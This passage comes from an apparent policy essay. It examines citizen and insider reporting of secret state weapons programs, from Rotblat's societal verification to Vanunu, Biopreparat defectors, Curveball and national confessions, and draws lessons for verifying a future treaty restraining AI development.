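The American answers add to this doubt. More Americans were willing to report to the inspectors than supported inspection. Many who opposed inspection said the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those willing to report often spoke of a citizen's duty to obey the law. A person who holds both views may well imagine reporting a criminal or a traitor rather than the Pentagon.

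In the poll, 84 percent of scientists and engineers, the people most likely to know of a violation, said they would report one, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. But the poll included only 51 scientists and engineers across all six countries. If most of them were American or Japanese, their profession may have made little difference, because at least 80 percent of the public in those countries also said they would report.

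A smaller test suggests that political outlook matters. Evan asked the questions of 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, and 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. Eighty-four percent of the scientists said they would report, compared with 59 percent of the veterans. A government hiding a weapons project would presumably hire people who thought more like the veterans.

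Portnoy reports that an "overwhelming percentage" of the Norwegians Galtung surveyed in 1964 favoured inspection by the people and were willing to take part. Norway had no nuclear weapons, so Norwegians were perhaps unlikely to imagine informing on their own country's weapons program.

Neither survey covered a dictatorship. Portnoy saw no reason to think Soviet citizens would be less willing, and pointed to their tradition of helping enforce the law through volunteer patrols and local "comrades' courts". Melman was more cautious. He argued that people who can't criticise their government without fear of reprisal are unlikely to report it to foreigners, and I think his argument is the better one. He concluded that inspectors in such countries would have to rely almost entirely on their own work unless conditions changed.

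Even in democracies, the polls are weak evidence of how people would behave. Grimes's estimates from real secrets suggest that very few insiders talk. Melman accepted that many people would not do what they had told pollsters they would, but his proposal needed only a few who did.

### Rotblat's right and duty

The end of the Cold War revived hopes of abolishing nuclear weapons, and in 1992 Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, introduced the term "societal verification". He argued that methods that catch 90 to 95 percent of violations are good enough for most weapons but not for a total nuclear ban, because even a few hidden bombs would let a country blackmail the rest. Citizens could report some of the violations that technical inspection misses. If inspection caught 90 percent of violations and citizens exposed half of the rest, together they would catch 95 percent.

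Rotblat wanted a treaty clause requiring every member to make reporting violations to the international authority both a right and a civic duty under its own law. Citizens who reported a violation would then no longer be committing treason. Making it a duty would also remove some of the stigma of disloyalty, because they would be doing what the law requires.

He was less keen on paying informants than Bohn or Szilard were. He thought people should report out of moral obligation, and that rewards might encourage false reports. To discourage hoaxes, the authority would ignore anonymous reports, check each informant's good faith before acting, and perhaps punish deliberate lies. Ignoring anonymous reports could silence the people in most danger, although the authority might be able to keep informants' names confidential.

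Organisations of scientists would also watch for signs that a secret program had started. They could keep a register of experts and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing, or when an institute hired more young scientists than its stated work required. This monitoring doesn't depend on anyone inside the project having the courage to speak.

Rotblat expected the system to put pressure even on dictatorships. If a country like Saddam Hussein's Iraq refused to join the treaty, others would assume that it wanted nuclear weapons and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept offices on its territory where citizens could report. This pressure could plausibly persuade a dictator to join, but he could then arrest people who visited the offices. The law would protect nobody unless the other members were ready to punish such arrests.

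Supporters tried to put the idea into practice in 2017, when governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Zia Mian, Tamara Patton and Alexander Glaser made the case for societal verification in a paper for the conference. Al-Sayed and colleagues recount that the negotiators did not agree to a "Rotblat clause", which would have set out how citizens could report and how the law would protect them. None of the nuclear-armed states took part in the talks, so the governments that declined to promise this protection had no arsenals of their own to hide.

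### Phones and open data

By 2012 the spread of smartphones had revived the idea of citizen reporting in a different form. Bansak imagined whole populations helping monitor a nuclear test ban by downloading an app that turned their phones into earthquake detectors. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior arms-control official at the US State Department, had discussed similar sensors, though she warned of technical, legal and political barriers. Volunteers had already mapped radiation after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Others had searched satellite images online for two climbers missing in the Andes and directed rescuers to within 1,000 feet of their bodies.

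These methods suit events that many people can observe. If thousands of phones record the same tremor, the readings corroborate one another, and one faulty phone matters little. But an engineer who knows about a secret workshop may be the only witness willing to speak, and a phone does little to make that engineer's report more credible.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) moved further from the original idea. It defined societal verification as governments and international bodies using information that individuals and experts produce, such as satellite images and social media posts, to check whether countries were keeping their treaties. This approach did not depend on asking citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies". That made it easier for governments to accept, but it left out the insiders whom Melman had considered essential.

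Online reporting also brought new dangers. In WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, the nonproliferation specialist Bryan Lee warned that people who share information on social networks are not anonymous. Computer scientists had traced posts back to their authors even after the social media company had removed identifying details, and governments control the gateways to the internet. False information also spreads easily, and supporters of a weapons program can use the same tools as its opponents. Lee preferred to rely on selected experts instead of the general public.

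Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, an Indian security analyst, thought it might be irresponsible even to encourage people in some countries to report on their governments. In Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim's *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, an online debate, she argued that officials could treat participants as unpatriotic or dangerous even if they had broken no law. Many people in developing countries also see arms control as a tool of Western domination and may not want to help enforce it.

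Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, from Malaysia, suggested appealing to business interests instead. Malaysia passed a strict export-control law in 2010, partly because of an investigation into whether a local engineering firm had made parts for Libya's uranium program. Professionals in such industries might report suspicious orders to protect their reputations and avoid penalties, whatever they thought of disarmament. Rajagopalan replied that this might work for large international companies, but that many smaller Indian firms did not even follow existing safety and security laws. The disagreement matters for AI too, because a covert project might buy its equipment through small, obscure suppliers.

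Al-Sayed and colleagues point out that most of today's volunteer analysts work in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study countries that Western governments already suspect. A satellite picture of an unexplained building leads to news reports, then calls for an investigation, then more pictures. Melman and Rotblat wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account, and Al-Sayed and colleagues warn that without this purpose, societal verification may increase distrust between countries. Under an AI agreement, American analysts who studied only Chinese data centers would mostly repeat the work of American intelligence agencies and would not help find a covert project at home.

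## What has happened when insiders exposed secret state weapons programs?

No major arms-control treaty adopted the protections that Melman and Rotblat proposed, so people who exposed secret weapons programs had to protect themselves. Some who gave accurate information went to prison, while the best-known informant to give false information received German citizenship.

### Germany between the wars

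The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having an air force. The army secretly evaded these limits during the 1920s. Melman summarises how it did so, drawing on a chapter that the statistician Emil Gumbel wrote for Melman's 1958 book. Factories made weapons alongside ordinary goods, and workers hid parts in hollow walls. The army kept crates of arms moving by rail so that they never stayed in a warehouse. Some Germans opposed this, but most regarded anyone who helped the Allied inspectors as a traitor. Gumbel concluded that large-scale illegal arms production requires the complicity of at least part of the government.

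In March 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne*, edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by the journalist Walter Kreiser that correctly accused the German army of building an air force and working with the Soviet Red Army. Both men were pacifists who wanted to stop the rearmament, and neither worked in the secret program or stood to gain from exposing it. In 1931 Germany's supreme court sentenced each of them to 18 months in prison for treason and betraying military secrets.

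Kreiser fled to France and published reports on the secret trial from there. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932, and an amnesty freed him in December. The Nazis arrested him again two months later and sent him to a concentration camp. He won the Nobel Peace Prize before he died in custody in 1938.

The Treaty of Versailles gave the two men no defence. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, explains that the court had ruled in 1923 that the treaty bound states but not their citizens. In the same case, it decided that the truth of a report affected only the punishment, not guilt. In 1928 it convicted two other journalists of treason over a story it considered false, reasoning that even a false report could help the Allies accuse Germany of breaking the treaty.

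Kreiser's article changed little. The Allied governments already knew about most of the rearmament and partly tolerated it, and their inspectors had left Germany in 1927. The German Foreign Office worried more about public opinion in France and Britain than about the Allied governments. For years it had persuaded prosecutors to drop such cases quietly, since a trial would suggest that Germany had something to hide. As the ministry had feared, when the court convicted Kreiser and Ossietzky, the *New York Evening Post* pointed out that the verdict had in effect confirmed the accusation.

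Tscheu also finds that the courts convicted journalists of treason in only 11 cases, most of them involving communists, although it is commonly believed that they jailed hundreds of journalists for exposing rearmament. One of the men convicted in 1928 had said beforehand that he wasn't worried about a trial, but he was a committed campaigner. An engineer with a family and a career in the arms industry might have found the same risk much more frightening.

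Melman compares Germany with Palestine under British rule, where a Jewish underground army made weapons for about twenty years. Some of its workshops had more than a hundred workers. The British suspected the workshops existed and searched house to house, but found no more than 1 percent of the weapons. Former leaders of the underground said they knew of no proven informer.

The simple leak model would not have predicted this. If 1,000 people had known the secret for twenty years, the chance of at least one report would have been 99 percent, even at the low rate Grimes estimated for the FBI laboratory. There may have been informers the leaders never discovered. But the case shows that the model can fail badly when people share a cause and see the inspectors as foreign rulers.

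### Photographs from Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona. He secretly photographed the underground plant where Israel produced plutonium and parts for nuclear weapons. After losing his job in 1985, he went to Australia, and the following year he told his story to the London *Sunday Times*. He said he acted because he opposed nuclear weapons.

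The newspaper asked nuclear scientists to question Vanunu and study the photographs. In October 1986 it reported that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outside experts had thought. By then Vanunu had disappeared. An Israeli agent had lured him from London to Rome, where other agents seized him and took him to Israel.

After Mordechai Vanunu exposed Israel's secret nuclear weapons program, an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners.

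Vanunu's evidence was much stronger than Kreiser's because experts could examine the photographs, but it had little effect on Israel's policy. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its program did not violate the treaty and inspectors had no right to visit the plant. Israel kept its weapons and still neither confirms nor denies having them.

### Two scientists from the Soviet biological program

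The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then greatly expanded its secret program, mainly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France in October 1989. He told intelligence officers that the program was much larger than the West believed.

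Western governments had suspected a violation since a 1979 anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military laboratory. Pasechnik could tell them which institutes to ask about. British and American leaders confronted the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who allowed their experts to visit several sites in January 1991.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, was one of the officials who tried to hide the truth from these visitors. Later that year he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and became convinced that the United States had no such program, contrary to what his superiors had told him. He moved to the United States in 1992 and largely confirmed Pasechnik's account. Russia's president acknowledged the program that year. But its military laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors, and Western governments were never sure that all the work had stopped.

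Both men had helped lead the work they exposed. Britain and the United States let them settle and work as scientists, and did not punish them for their part in the weapons work. This resembled leniency, but it came from governments that had not committed the violation.

Biopreparat shows how long a large secret can last. Suppose 30,000 people worked there for 15 years before Pasechnik defected. If there was a 50% chance of a defection by then, as Grimes assumed for his cases, each person's yearly chance of defecting was about 1 in 650,000, lower than Grimes's figure for PRISM. Many of the 30,000 knew only a small part of the program, so the rate among those who understood it must have been higher.

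### Hussein Kamel's defection

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Until 1995, Iraq denied having made any biological weapons. In August of that year, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan after a family feud. He hoped to lead the opposition to Saddam.

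Iraq soon handed over a large cache of documents and confessed to much more than it had before. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission (2005), which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate American intelligence on weapons, Iraq admitted producing 30,165 litres of biological agent. American agencies had estimated before the war that it might have produced up to 1,000 litres.

Kamel's defection was only part of the reason Iraq confessed. Earlier in 1995, UN inspectors had shown Iraqi officials evidence that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. The defection added to the pressure because the officials had to assume that Kamel would tell the inspectors everything. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the destruction of Iraq's main biological weapons plant.

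Kamel received little support from the Iraqi opposition. In February 1996 he accepted Saddam's promise of a pardon and returned to Iraq, where gunmen killed him within days.

He had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This was largely true, and the Commission notes that Saddam had ordered him to destroy the biological weapons in 1991. But American agencies had once badly underestimated Iraq, and in 1997 they still believed it was hiding parts of its program. The experience made them more willing to believe the next informant, who said the program was growing.

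### Curveball

In November 1999 an Iraqi named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. He also said he had witnessed an accident that killed several coworkers. German and American officials gave him the codename Curveball.

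The BND passed Curveball's claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The BND would not let Americans question him, and said he refused to speak to them. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), he spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans translated this into German, and the Americans translated it back into English.

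The Commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to check whether he was honest. Its staff saw the agency as a "conduit" and thought a source was sound if analysts believed what he said. CIA analysts did check whether the story was plausible. The technical details made sense, American contractors found that the design worked, and other intelligence confirmed that some of the buildings were where he had said, but none of this showed that Iraq had built the trucks.

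There were plenty of reasons for doubt.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The only American to meet him before the war found him hung over. He spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none. | The American told CIA officials informally, but put the concern in an email to supervisors only in February 2003. |
| Early 2001 | The BND called him "out of control" and could not find him. | The CIA did not tell analysts at other agencies. |
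| 2001 | Images showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks used. | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service said some of his behaviour was typical of people who invent stories. | The same service thought much of his information was true, and analysts kept their confidence in him. |
| Autumn 2002 | A German official reportedly told the CIA's Tyler Drumheller that he was "crazy" and might be making it up. | Drumheller passed this on, but did not know how much depended on Curveball. |
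| December 2002 | Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that the CIA should not rely on him. | An analyst who trusted him won the argument. |

Some of these exchanges are disputed. According to Prados, CIA director George Tenet wrote that the German official later denied calling Curveball a fabricator and said he had only warned that nobody could verify the information. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* reports that German officials also insisted they had made this clear.

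Analysts believed Curveball partly because they expected Iraq to hide its weapons well. When years of searching failed to find the trucks he described, they took this as a sign of skilful concealment. His story fit this reasoning because a mobile factory is supposed to be hard to find. The Commission saw no sign that the analysts had considered that the trucks might not exist.

Three other informants also seemed to support Curveball, each with one report about mobile plants. One of them took back his claim in October 2003. American officials had judged another to be a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, so analysts used it again a few months later. The main American intelligence assessment, in October 2002, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. In fact that claim rested almost entirely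 on one man, Curveball, who had given about a hundred reports.

On 20 December 2002 the BND again refused the CIA access to the source, but agreed that the United States could use his information in public. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account. Nobody had told Powell that the source was probably a fabricator. The CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, has said that he didn't know this either and would never have let Powell use the material if he had. Drumheller said he had warned McLaughlin in person.

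The United States invaded Iraq the following month. In May the CIA announced the discovery of two trailers that it thought were probably mobile weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs and said some of the parts resembled those he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. They also found that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and found no evidence that it had built mobile plants.

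The CIA was slow to admit the mistake. One of its analysts in Iraq had reported serious doubts about Curveball in 2003. But the Commission found that late that year the agency was reluctant to call him a fabricator "because of concerns about how this would look" to its leaders (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The CIA gained access to him in March 2004, according to The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’*, and withdrew his reports in May.

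The war killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. One asylum seeker supplied the most alarming part of Powell's speech, but he can't fairly be blamed for all of these deaths, since the Bush administration had other arguments for war and might well have invaded without him.

Janabi's motives are uncertain. Bob Drogin, who wrote a book about the case, argues in Harper's *Six Questions for Bob Drogin on Curveball and the Iraq War* (2007) that Janabi lied to get asylum and did not intend to start a war. In 2011 Janabi gave a more heroic explanation, saying he was proud of having helped to bring down a dictator (Fox News, *Iraqi defector admits lying about WMD to topple Saddam Hussein*). The timing of his reports fits Drogin's explanation better. Henoch noticed that he was "more forthcoming and cooperative when he needed resettlement assistance", and that his reporting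 declined once he had the German equivalent of a green card.

The BND may have had a chance to stop him early. DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report* quotes Janabi as saying that he backed down when the BND told him his former boss denied the story, but that the agency kept taking him seriously. The Week's *Exposed* reports that he worked for several years as a paid informant and became a German citizen in 2008.

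An AI verifier could make the same mistake if it offered asylum in return for alarming information. It would be safer to base asylum on the danger the informant faces and to pay rewards only for confirmed reports. The verifier should also insist on questioning the informant directly. If a friendly government refuses access, the verifier can still use the tip to decide where to look, but should not treat it as proof.

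### Visas for Iraqi scientists

While the CIA argued about Curveball, UN inspectors were trying to question scientists who still lived in Iraq. Resolution 1441, which the Security Council passed in November 2002, gave the inspectors the right to interview scientists inside or outside the country without Iraqi officials present, and to take the scientists' families abroad. The Institute for Science and International Security (2002) had quoted these terms from the American draft in a letter urging senators to support a related bill that would offer the scientists visas.

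The Senate passed that bill in 2002, but the House failed to act on it, as Senator Patrick Leahy later complained. In January 2003, six senators introduced a new version that would have given permanent residence to up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists, along with their families, if the scientists shared what they knew. The Senate approved it unanimously on 20 March, a day after the war began, according to The Scientist's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*. The last action listed by the legislation tracker LegiList is the bill's referral to a House subcommittee, so the offer apparently never became law.

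The inspectors therefore had little to offer beyond a private room. Even that was difficult to arrange, as figures from the IAEA (2003), Britain's Iraq Inquiry and the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* show. (The IAEA is the UN's nuclear agency. The table covers only the separate UN team that looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.)

| By | Scientists asked for a private interview | Private interviews agreed or held |
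|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2003 | 16 | 0 |
| Early March 2003 | 38 | 10 |
| End of inspections, March 2003 | 54 | 14 |

At first the scientists insisted on having a witness. The nuclear inspectors also had trouble getting private interviews. They interviewed 17 people from a list of 430 key staff, and only two agreed to speak alone without a tape recorder, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Even so, the inspectors said most of the interviews significantly improved their understanding of Iraq's nuclear capabilities.

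Iraqi scientists might have spoken more frankly abroad, but in January Iraq would not let them leave the country to be interviewed, *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003) reported. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, also wanted the United States to guarantee that anyone he took abroad could either get asylum or return safely, according to Gulf News' *Interviews begin with n-experts*. The IAEA settled the terms for such interviews shortly before the inspections stopped, too late to hold any.

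None of these scientists exposed a hidden weapons program, and they had no hidden weapons to report. They did fear Saddam, and many American officials at the time blamed that fear for the lack of disclosures. But by mid-May 2003, when Saddam was out of power and many senior scientists were in custody, questioning had produced no important leads, according to the Acronym Institute.

When scientists are afraid to talk, their silence is weak evidence that their country has no banned weapons. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country has them. If there is a 90 percent chance that frightened scientists would all stay silent even if the weapons existed, their silence should lower the official's estimate only to 47 percent. If safe interviews abroad cut the chance of such silence to 30 percent, the same silence should lower the estimate to 23 percent. Protecting informants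 can therefore be useful even if nobody reports anything, because it makes their silence stronger evidence that the weapons don't exist.

The visa bill might also have attracted false reports. An Iraqi scientist who wanted to leave but whose weapons work had ended in 1991 had a reason to claim that it had continued. The verifier of an AI agreement could reduce this temptation by rewarding evidence that a project has stopped as highly as evidence that it continues.

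In *Weapons Scientists as Whistle Blowers*, Levi (2004) blames the failure on timing and recommends a permanent American program for scientists from any country suspected of building such weapons. He also wants international agreements to protect the informants, so that the program doesn't look like a tool of American intelligence. A permanent offer would have been better than a bill introduced in the middle of a crisis, but it could not have forced Iraq to let the scientists leave.

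### When a report made a difference

The cases differ most in how long the disclosure took and who was able to check it.

| Informant | Program began | Disclosure | Who could check the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreiser | Early 1920s | 1929 | Allied intelligence, but no inspectors |
| Vanunu | Late 1950s | 1986 | Scientists who studied his photographs |
| Pasechnik | Early 1970s | 1989 | Western experts on site visits, and later Alibek |
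| Kamel | Mid-1980s | 1995 | UN inspectors already working in Iraq |
| Curveball | No such program | 2000 | UN inspectors, but only from November 2002 |

These famous cases are not a fair sample. The real programs among them all came to light, like the secrets Grimes studied, so they probably make disclosure look easier than it is. The cases also leave out insiders whom the police caught before they could talk, and informants whom intelligence agencies have never named, some of whom may have been very effective.

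With that caution, the delays are discouraging, because a covert AI project could finish long before an insider like Vanunu or Alibek spoke. Vanunu had worked at Dimona for nine years before he left, and Alibek had spent about 17 years in the Soviet program, although most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first spoke up within a year.

Insiders may have delayed partly because they first needed to leave their countries. Vanunu, Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel all spoke after leaving, and Vanunu and Kamel suffered when they came back under their governments' control. A state with a covert AI project could forbid its researchers to travel, as Iraq did. But it would lose some of the benefits of foreign conferences and business trips, and a sudden ban might make other countries suspicious.

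Pasechnik and Kamel achieved the most because other people could act on what they knew. Governments already suspected the Soviet Union and Iraq, and each country had signed or accepted a ban that gave outsiders grounds to demand answers. Vanunu had better physical evidence than either man, but no inspector could act on it. The influence of a report is a poor guide to its truth, since Curveball's report had a far greater effect than Vanunu's even though nobody had confirmed it.

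If an engineer gave the location of a hidden AI data center, a verifier could look for its power supply and cooling equipment, and inspectors could visit if they had access. It would be much harder to check a claim that a state had scattered its chips among hundreds of ordinary server rooms. As with Curveball's trucks, each failed search could seem to confirm how well the state had hidden the chips. Before searching, the verifier should therefore ask the informant for details that an inspection could disprove, such as an address, a serial number or the name of a colleague, and decide how many failures would justify rejecting the story.

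## Why are these schemes harder to use against states, and can a treaty fix that?

Pasechnik and Kamel had to reach another country before they could safely speak. An employee who reports a company can usually stay in their own country, because the government that receives the report also has power over the company. Leniency and informant rewards rely on that power.

| What a scheme needs | When a company hides the project | When a state hides it |
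|---|---|---|
| An authority above the offender | Its own government | Other states, which can apply pressure but can't give orders |
| A fine that someone can collect | Courts can seize the company's assets | Other states can freeze assets abroad or cut off trade |
| The power to grant immunity | A national prosecutor | Mainly the government that is cheating |
| Protection from retaliation | Courts and labor law | Usually only escape or anonymity |
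| A safe channel | A lawyer, a phone or a website | The state may watch all of these |
| Accomplices with separate interests | Suppliers, partner firms and staff | Agencies that answer to the same leaders, though allies may differ |

### When reporting is treason

No court can make a state pay a fine. Other governments can freeze its foreign assets or stop selling it chips, but this rarely produces money that an informant could share. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls the SEC program a "direct model" for rewarding people who expose secret AI projects. But the SEC pays informants a share of the money it collects, and a similar program would usually collect nothing from a state. The other members of a restraint agreement would therefore need a standing fund to pay informants, like the one suggested for AI companies.

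Immunity is also harder to guarantee. An international verifier could promise an engineer that no other member country will prosecute, but the engineer mainly fears the police at home. A restraint agreement could oblige each state to write immunity into its own law in advance. A state that later ran a covert project would then have to repeal that law or ignore it. The convictions of Kreiser and Ossietzky suggest that judges might help the state ignore it.

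Governments normally classify military work, and telling a foreign body about it can count as treason even if the work breaks a treaty, so reporting is much riskier. The AI engineer in the earlier example expected to lose $25 million by reporting, and would accept that for a $100 million award if the chance of payment was above 25 percent. Suppose the engineer now also faces a 40 percent chance of capture, and considers prison as bad as losing $200 million. The expected loss rises to $105 million, so the award is too small even if payment is certain. Helping the engineer escape can be worth more than a larger award. If a safe way out of the country cut the chance of capture to 5 percent, the expected loss would fall to $35 million, and the engineer would report if the chance of payment was above 35 percent.

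A foreign reward can also make the informant's position worse. Someone who takes $100 million from abroad for secret information has done what a paid spy does, and prosecutors can use the payment as evidence. The government can tell other staff that their colleague sold out the country, which might discourage people who would have reported out of conscience.

The people and organisations inside a state project have less reason to fear one another than the members of a cartel do. A ministry, an army laboratory and a state-owned chip maker all answer to the same leaders. Rival agencies may dislike each other, but none can win a pardon by confessing first, because the leaders who would grant it are hiding the project too.

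### Could a state confess?

For a state, leniency would mean that other governments promise lighter treatment in return for full disclosure. For example, they could agree to withhold sanctions and let the state keep its lawful data centers. The cases of three governments that admitted to secret nuclear work show how such a deal might turn out.

**South Africa** had the least to fear. In March 1993 President F.W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. He pointed out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require this disclosure, because South Africa had destroyed the bombs before it joined in 1991 (de Klerk, 1993). Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, says the government had considered announcing this when it joined but decided against it.

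Staying silent later began to hurt South Africa. After Iraq's secret program was discovered, some countries alleged that South Africa was hiding enriched uranium, and de Klerk complained that the suspicion was harming the country's commercial nuclear industry. The CIA's *Nuclear Weapons Program Disclosed* (1993), written the day after de Klerk's speech, also describes the disclosure as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad. Inspectors had not forced the disclosure. Six months earlier, they had reported nothing to suggest that South Africa's inventory was incomplete, but the inventory covered existing material and facilities, not weapons that no longer existed.

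**Libya** came closest to a cartel member's bargain. It had accepted nuclear inspections since 1980 while secretly importing equipment and documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts, it announced that it would give up its banned weapons programs. The IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its obligations, but it reported the case to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for putting things right (Annan, 2004, *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*). The Council took note of this six weeks after the letter (UN Security Council, 2004, *Statement by the President of the Security Council*).

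Like a cartel member that confesses, Libya also exposed its partners. According to Security Council Report's *UN IAEA Documents*, inspectors found that it had imported nuclear material from countries including China and Pakistan.

The bargain looked less attractive after 2011, when NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, whom the rebels then killed. The intervention had other causes, but a government considering a similar confession would notice that disarming had not protected him.

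**South Korea** confessed because inspectors were gaining more power. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the agency asked to visit a laser laboratory in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. An additional protocol that widened the inspectors' rights came into force in February 2004. The institute that ran the laboratory had worried that the protocol would make its experiments hard to hide, and it confessed to its ministry that June, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*.

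In August South Korea's government told the IAEA that scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. It said the institute's president alone had authorised the work, which involved about 14 scientists. This first declaration was incomplete, and inspectors had to uncover some of the other uranium work themselves. Earlier that year the government had also admitted that scientists separated plutonium in 1982. Inspectors had found suspicious particles in 1997 and asked about them in 1999, but the government admitted the plutonium work only after a second set of samples confirmed the first.

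According to the IAEA (2004), the board expressed "serious concern" but also welcomed South Korea's cooperation and noted that the quantities were not significant. The Arms Control Association reported that the board did not refer the country to the Security Council, although many people had expected it to.

| | South Africa, 1993 | Libya, 2003 | South Korea, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it broken a treaty obligation? | No | Yes | Yes |
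| Was the secret work continuing? | No | Yes | No sign of it |
| Did outsiders already suspect something? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who else could have confessed? | The few insiders; de Klerk said no other country had helped | Foreign suppliers | The scientists and their institute |
| Did it receive lighter treatment? | It had no violation to excuse | Yes | Yes |

None of these governments was trying to confess before another state did. South Korea's institute resembles a company that expects investigators to arrive soon, but its government had no partner government that might report it first. South Africa had already ended its programme, and its speech was more an attempt to ease other countries' suspicions.

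It also matters how much each secret was still worth. By the formula in the first example of cheating, silence is worth (1 − p)G − pS, where G is the project's value, S the sanction and p the chance of exposure. If leniency reduces the sanction to L, and the state has to give up the project, confession is worth −L. The state should therefore confess if p is greater than

(G + L)/(G + S).

Suppose the sanction is 50 and leniency reduces it to 5. A state whose project has become worthless should confess if the chance of exposure is above 10 percent. If the project is worth 100, the chance has to exceed 70 percent, and if it is worth 1,000, about 96 percent. De Klerk concluded that the bombs were superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations, so the project's value was zero or less. A government that thinks it is months away from a decisive lead in AI would value its project very highly,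 so it should confess only if exposure is almost certain.

Other members could offer benefits, such as access to advanced chips, as well as a pardon. If these benefits were worth 20 more than any remaining penalty, L would be −20, and the threshold for the project worth 100 would fall from 70 to 53 percent. But such an offer could encourage other states to start a project just to trade it for the benefits.

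States would also need to know in advance how others would treat a confession. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea admitted the same kinds of breach as Iran and escaped without "even a slap on the wrist", while Iran faced an indefinite investigation. There were reasons for the difference. The IAEA's board deplored Iran's lack of cooperation in a June 2004 resolution listed by Security Council Report, and *Statement by U.S. Ambassador Kenneth C. Brill to the IAEA Board* (2004) had already contrasted Iran's case with Libya's. But American cartel leniency only began to work once prosecutors gave up their discretion, and a government with few friends on the board could hardly have counted on South Korea's treatment.

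### Allies and suppliers

States that collaborate on banned research could provide some of the rivalry that is missing inside a single government. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid members from funding, hosting or otherwise assisting such research. Its commentary gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for its part, so each could have a violation to confess.

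The draft treaty does not promise lighter treatment to the first government to report a violation it took part in. After finding a violation, the Executive Council "can" require more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, which leaves the outcome open. A clause guaranteeing that the first partner to report would keep its own chips and escape sanctions would be much closer to the leniency offered to cartel members.

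Even that might not persuade a close ally. A country that depends on its partner for defence could lose that protection by reporting, and a pardon from the verifier would not replace it. A country that only sells chips or electricity has less to lose, and may also fear that its customer will confess first, as Libya did.

Pakistan's response to the Libyan affair shows how a government can use a pardon to limit exposure. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day and did not let foreign investigators question him. Under a restraint agreement, a pardon should therefore count only if the person answers the verifier's questions.

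### Paying other countries' citizens

A state does not need a treaty to pay informants. The US State Department has run its Rewards for Justice program since 1984 and had paid out more than $250 million by December 2024, according to RedState's *Feds Offer 5 Million Dollar Reward for Intel on North Koreans* (2024). That is about $6 million a year on average, far less than the SEC now pays.

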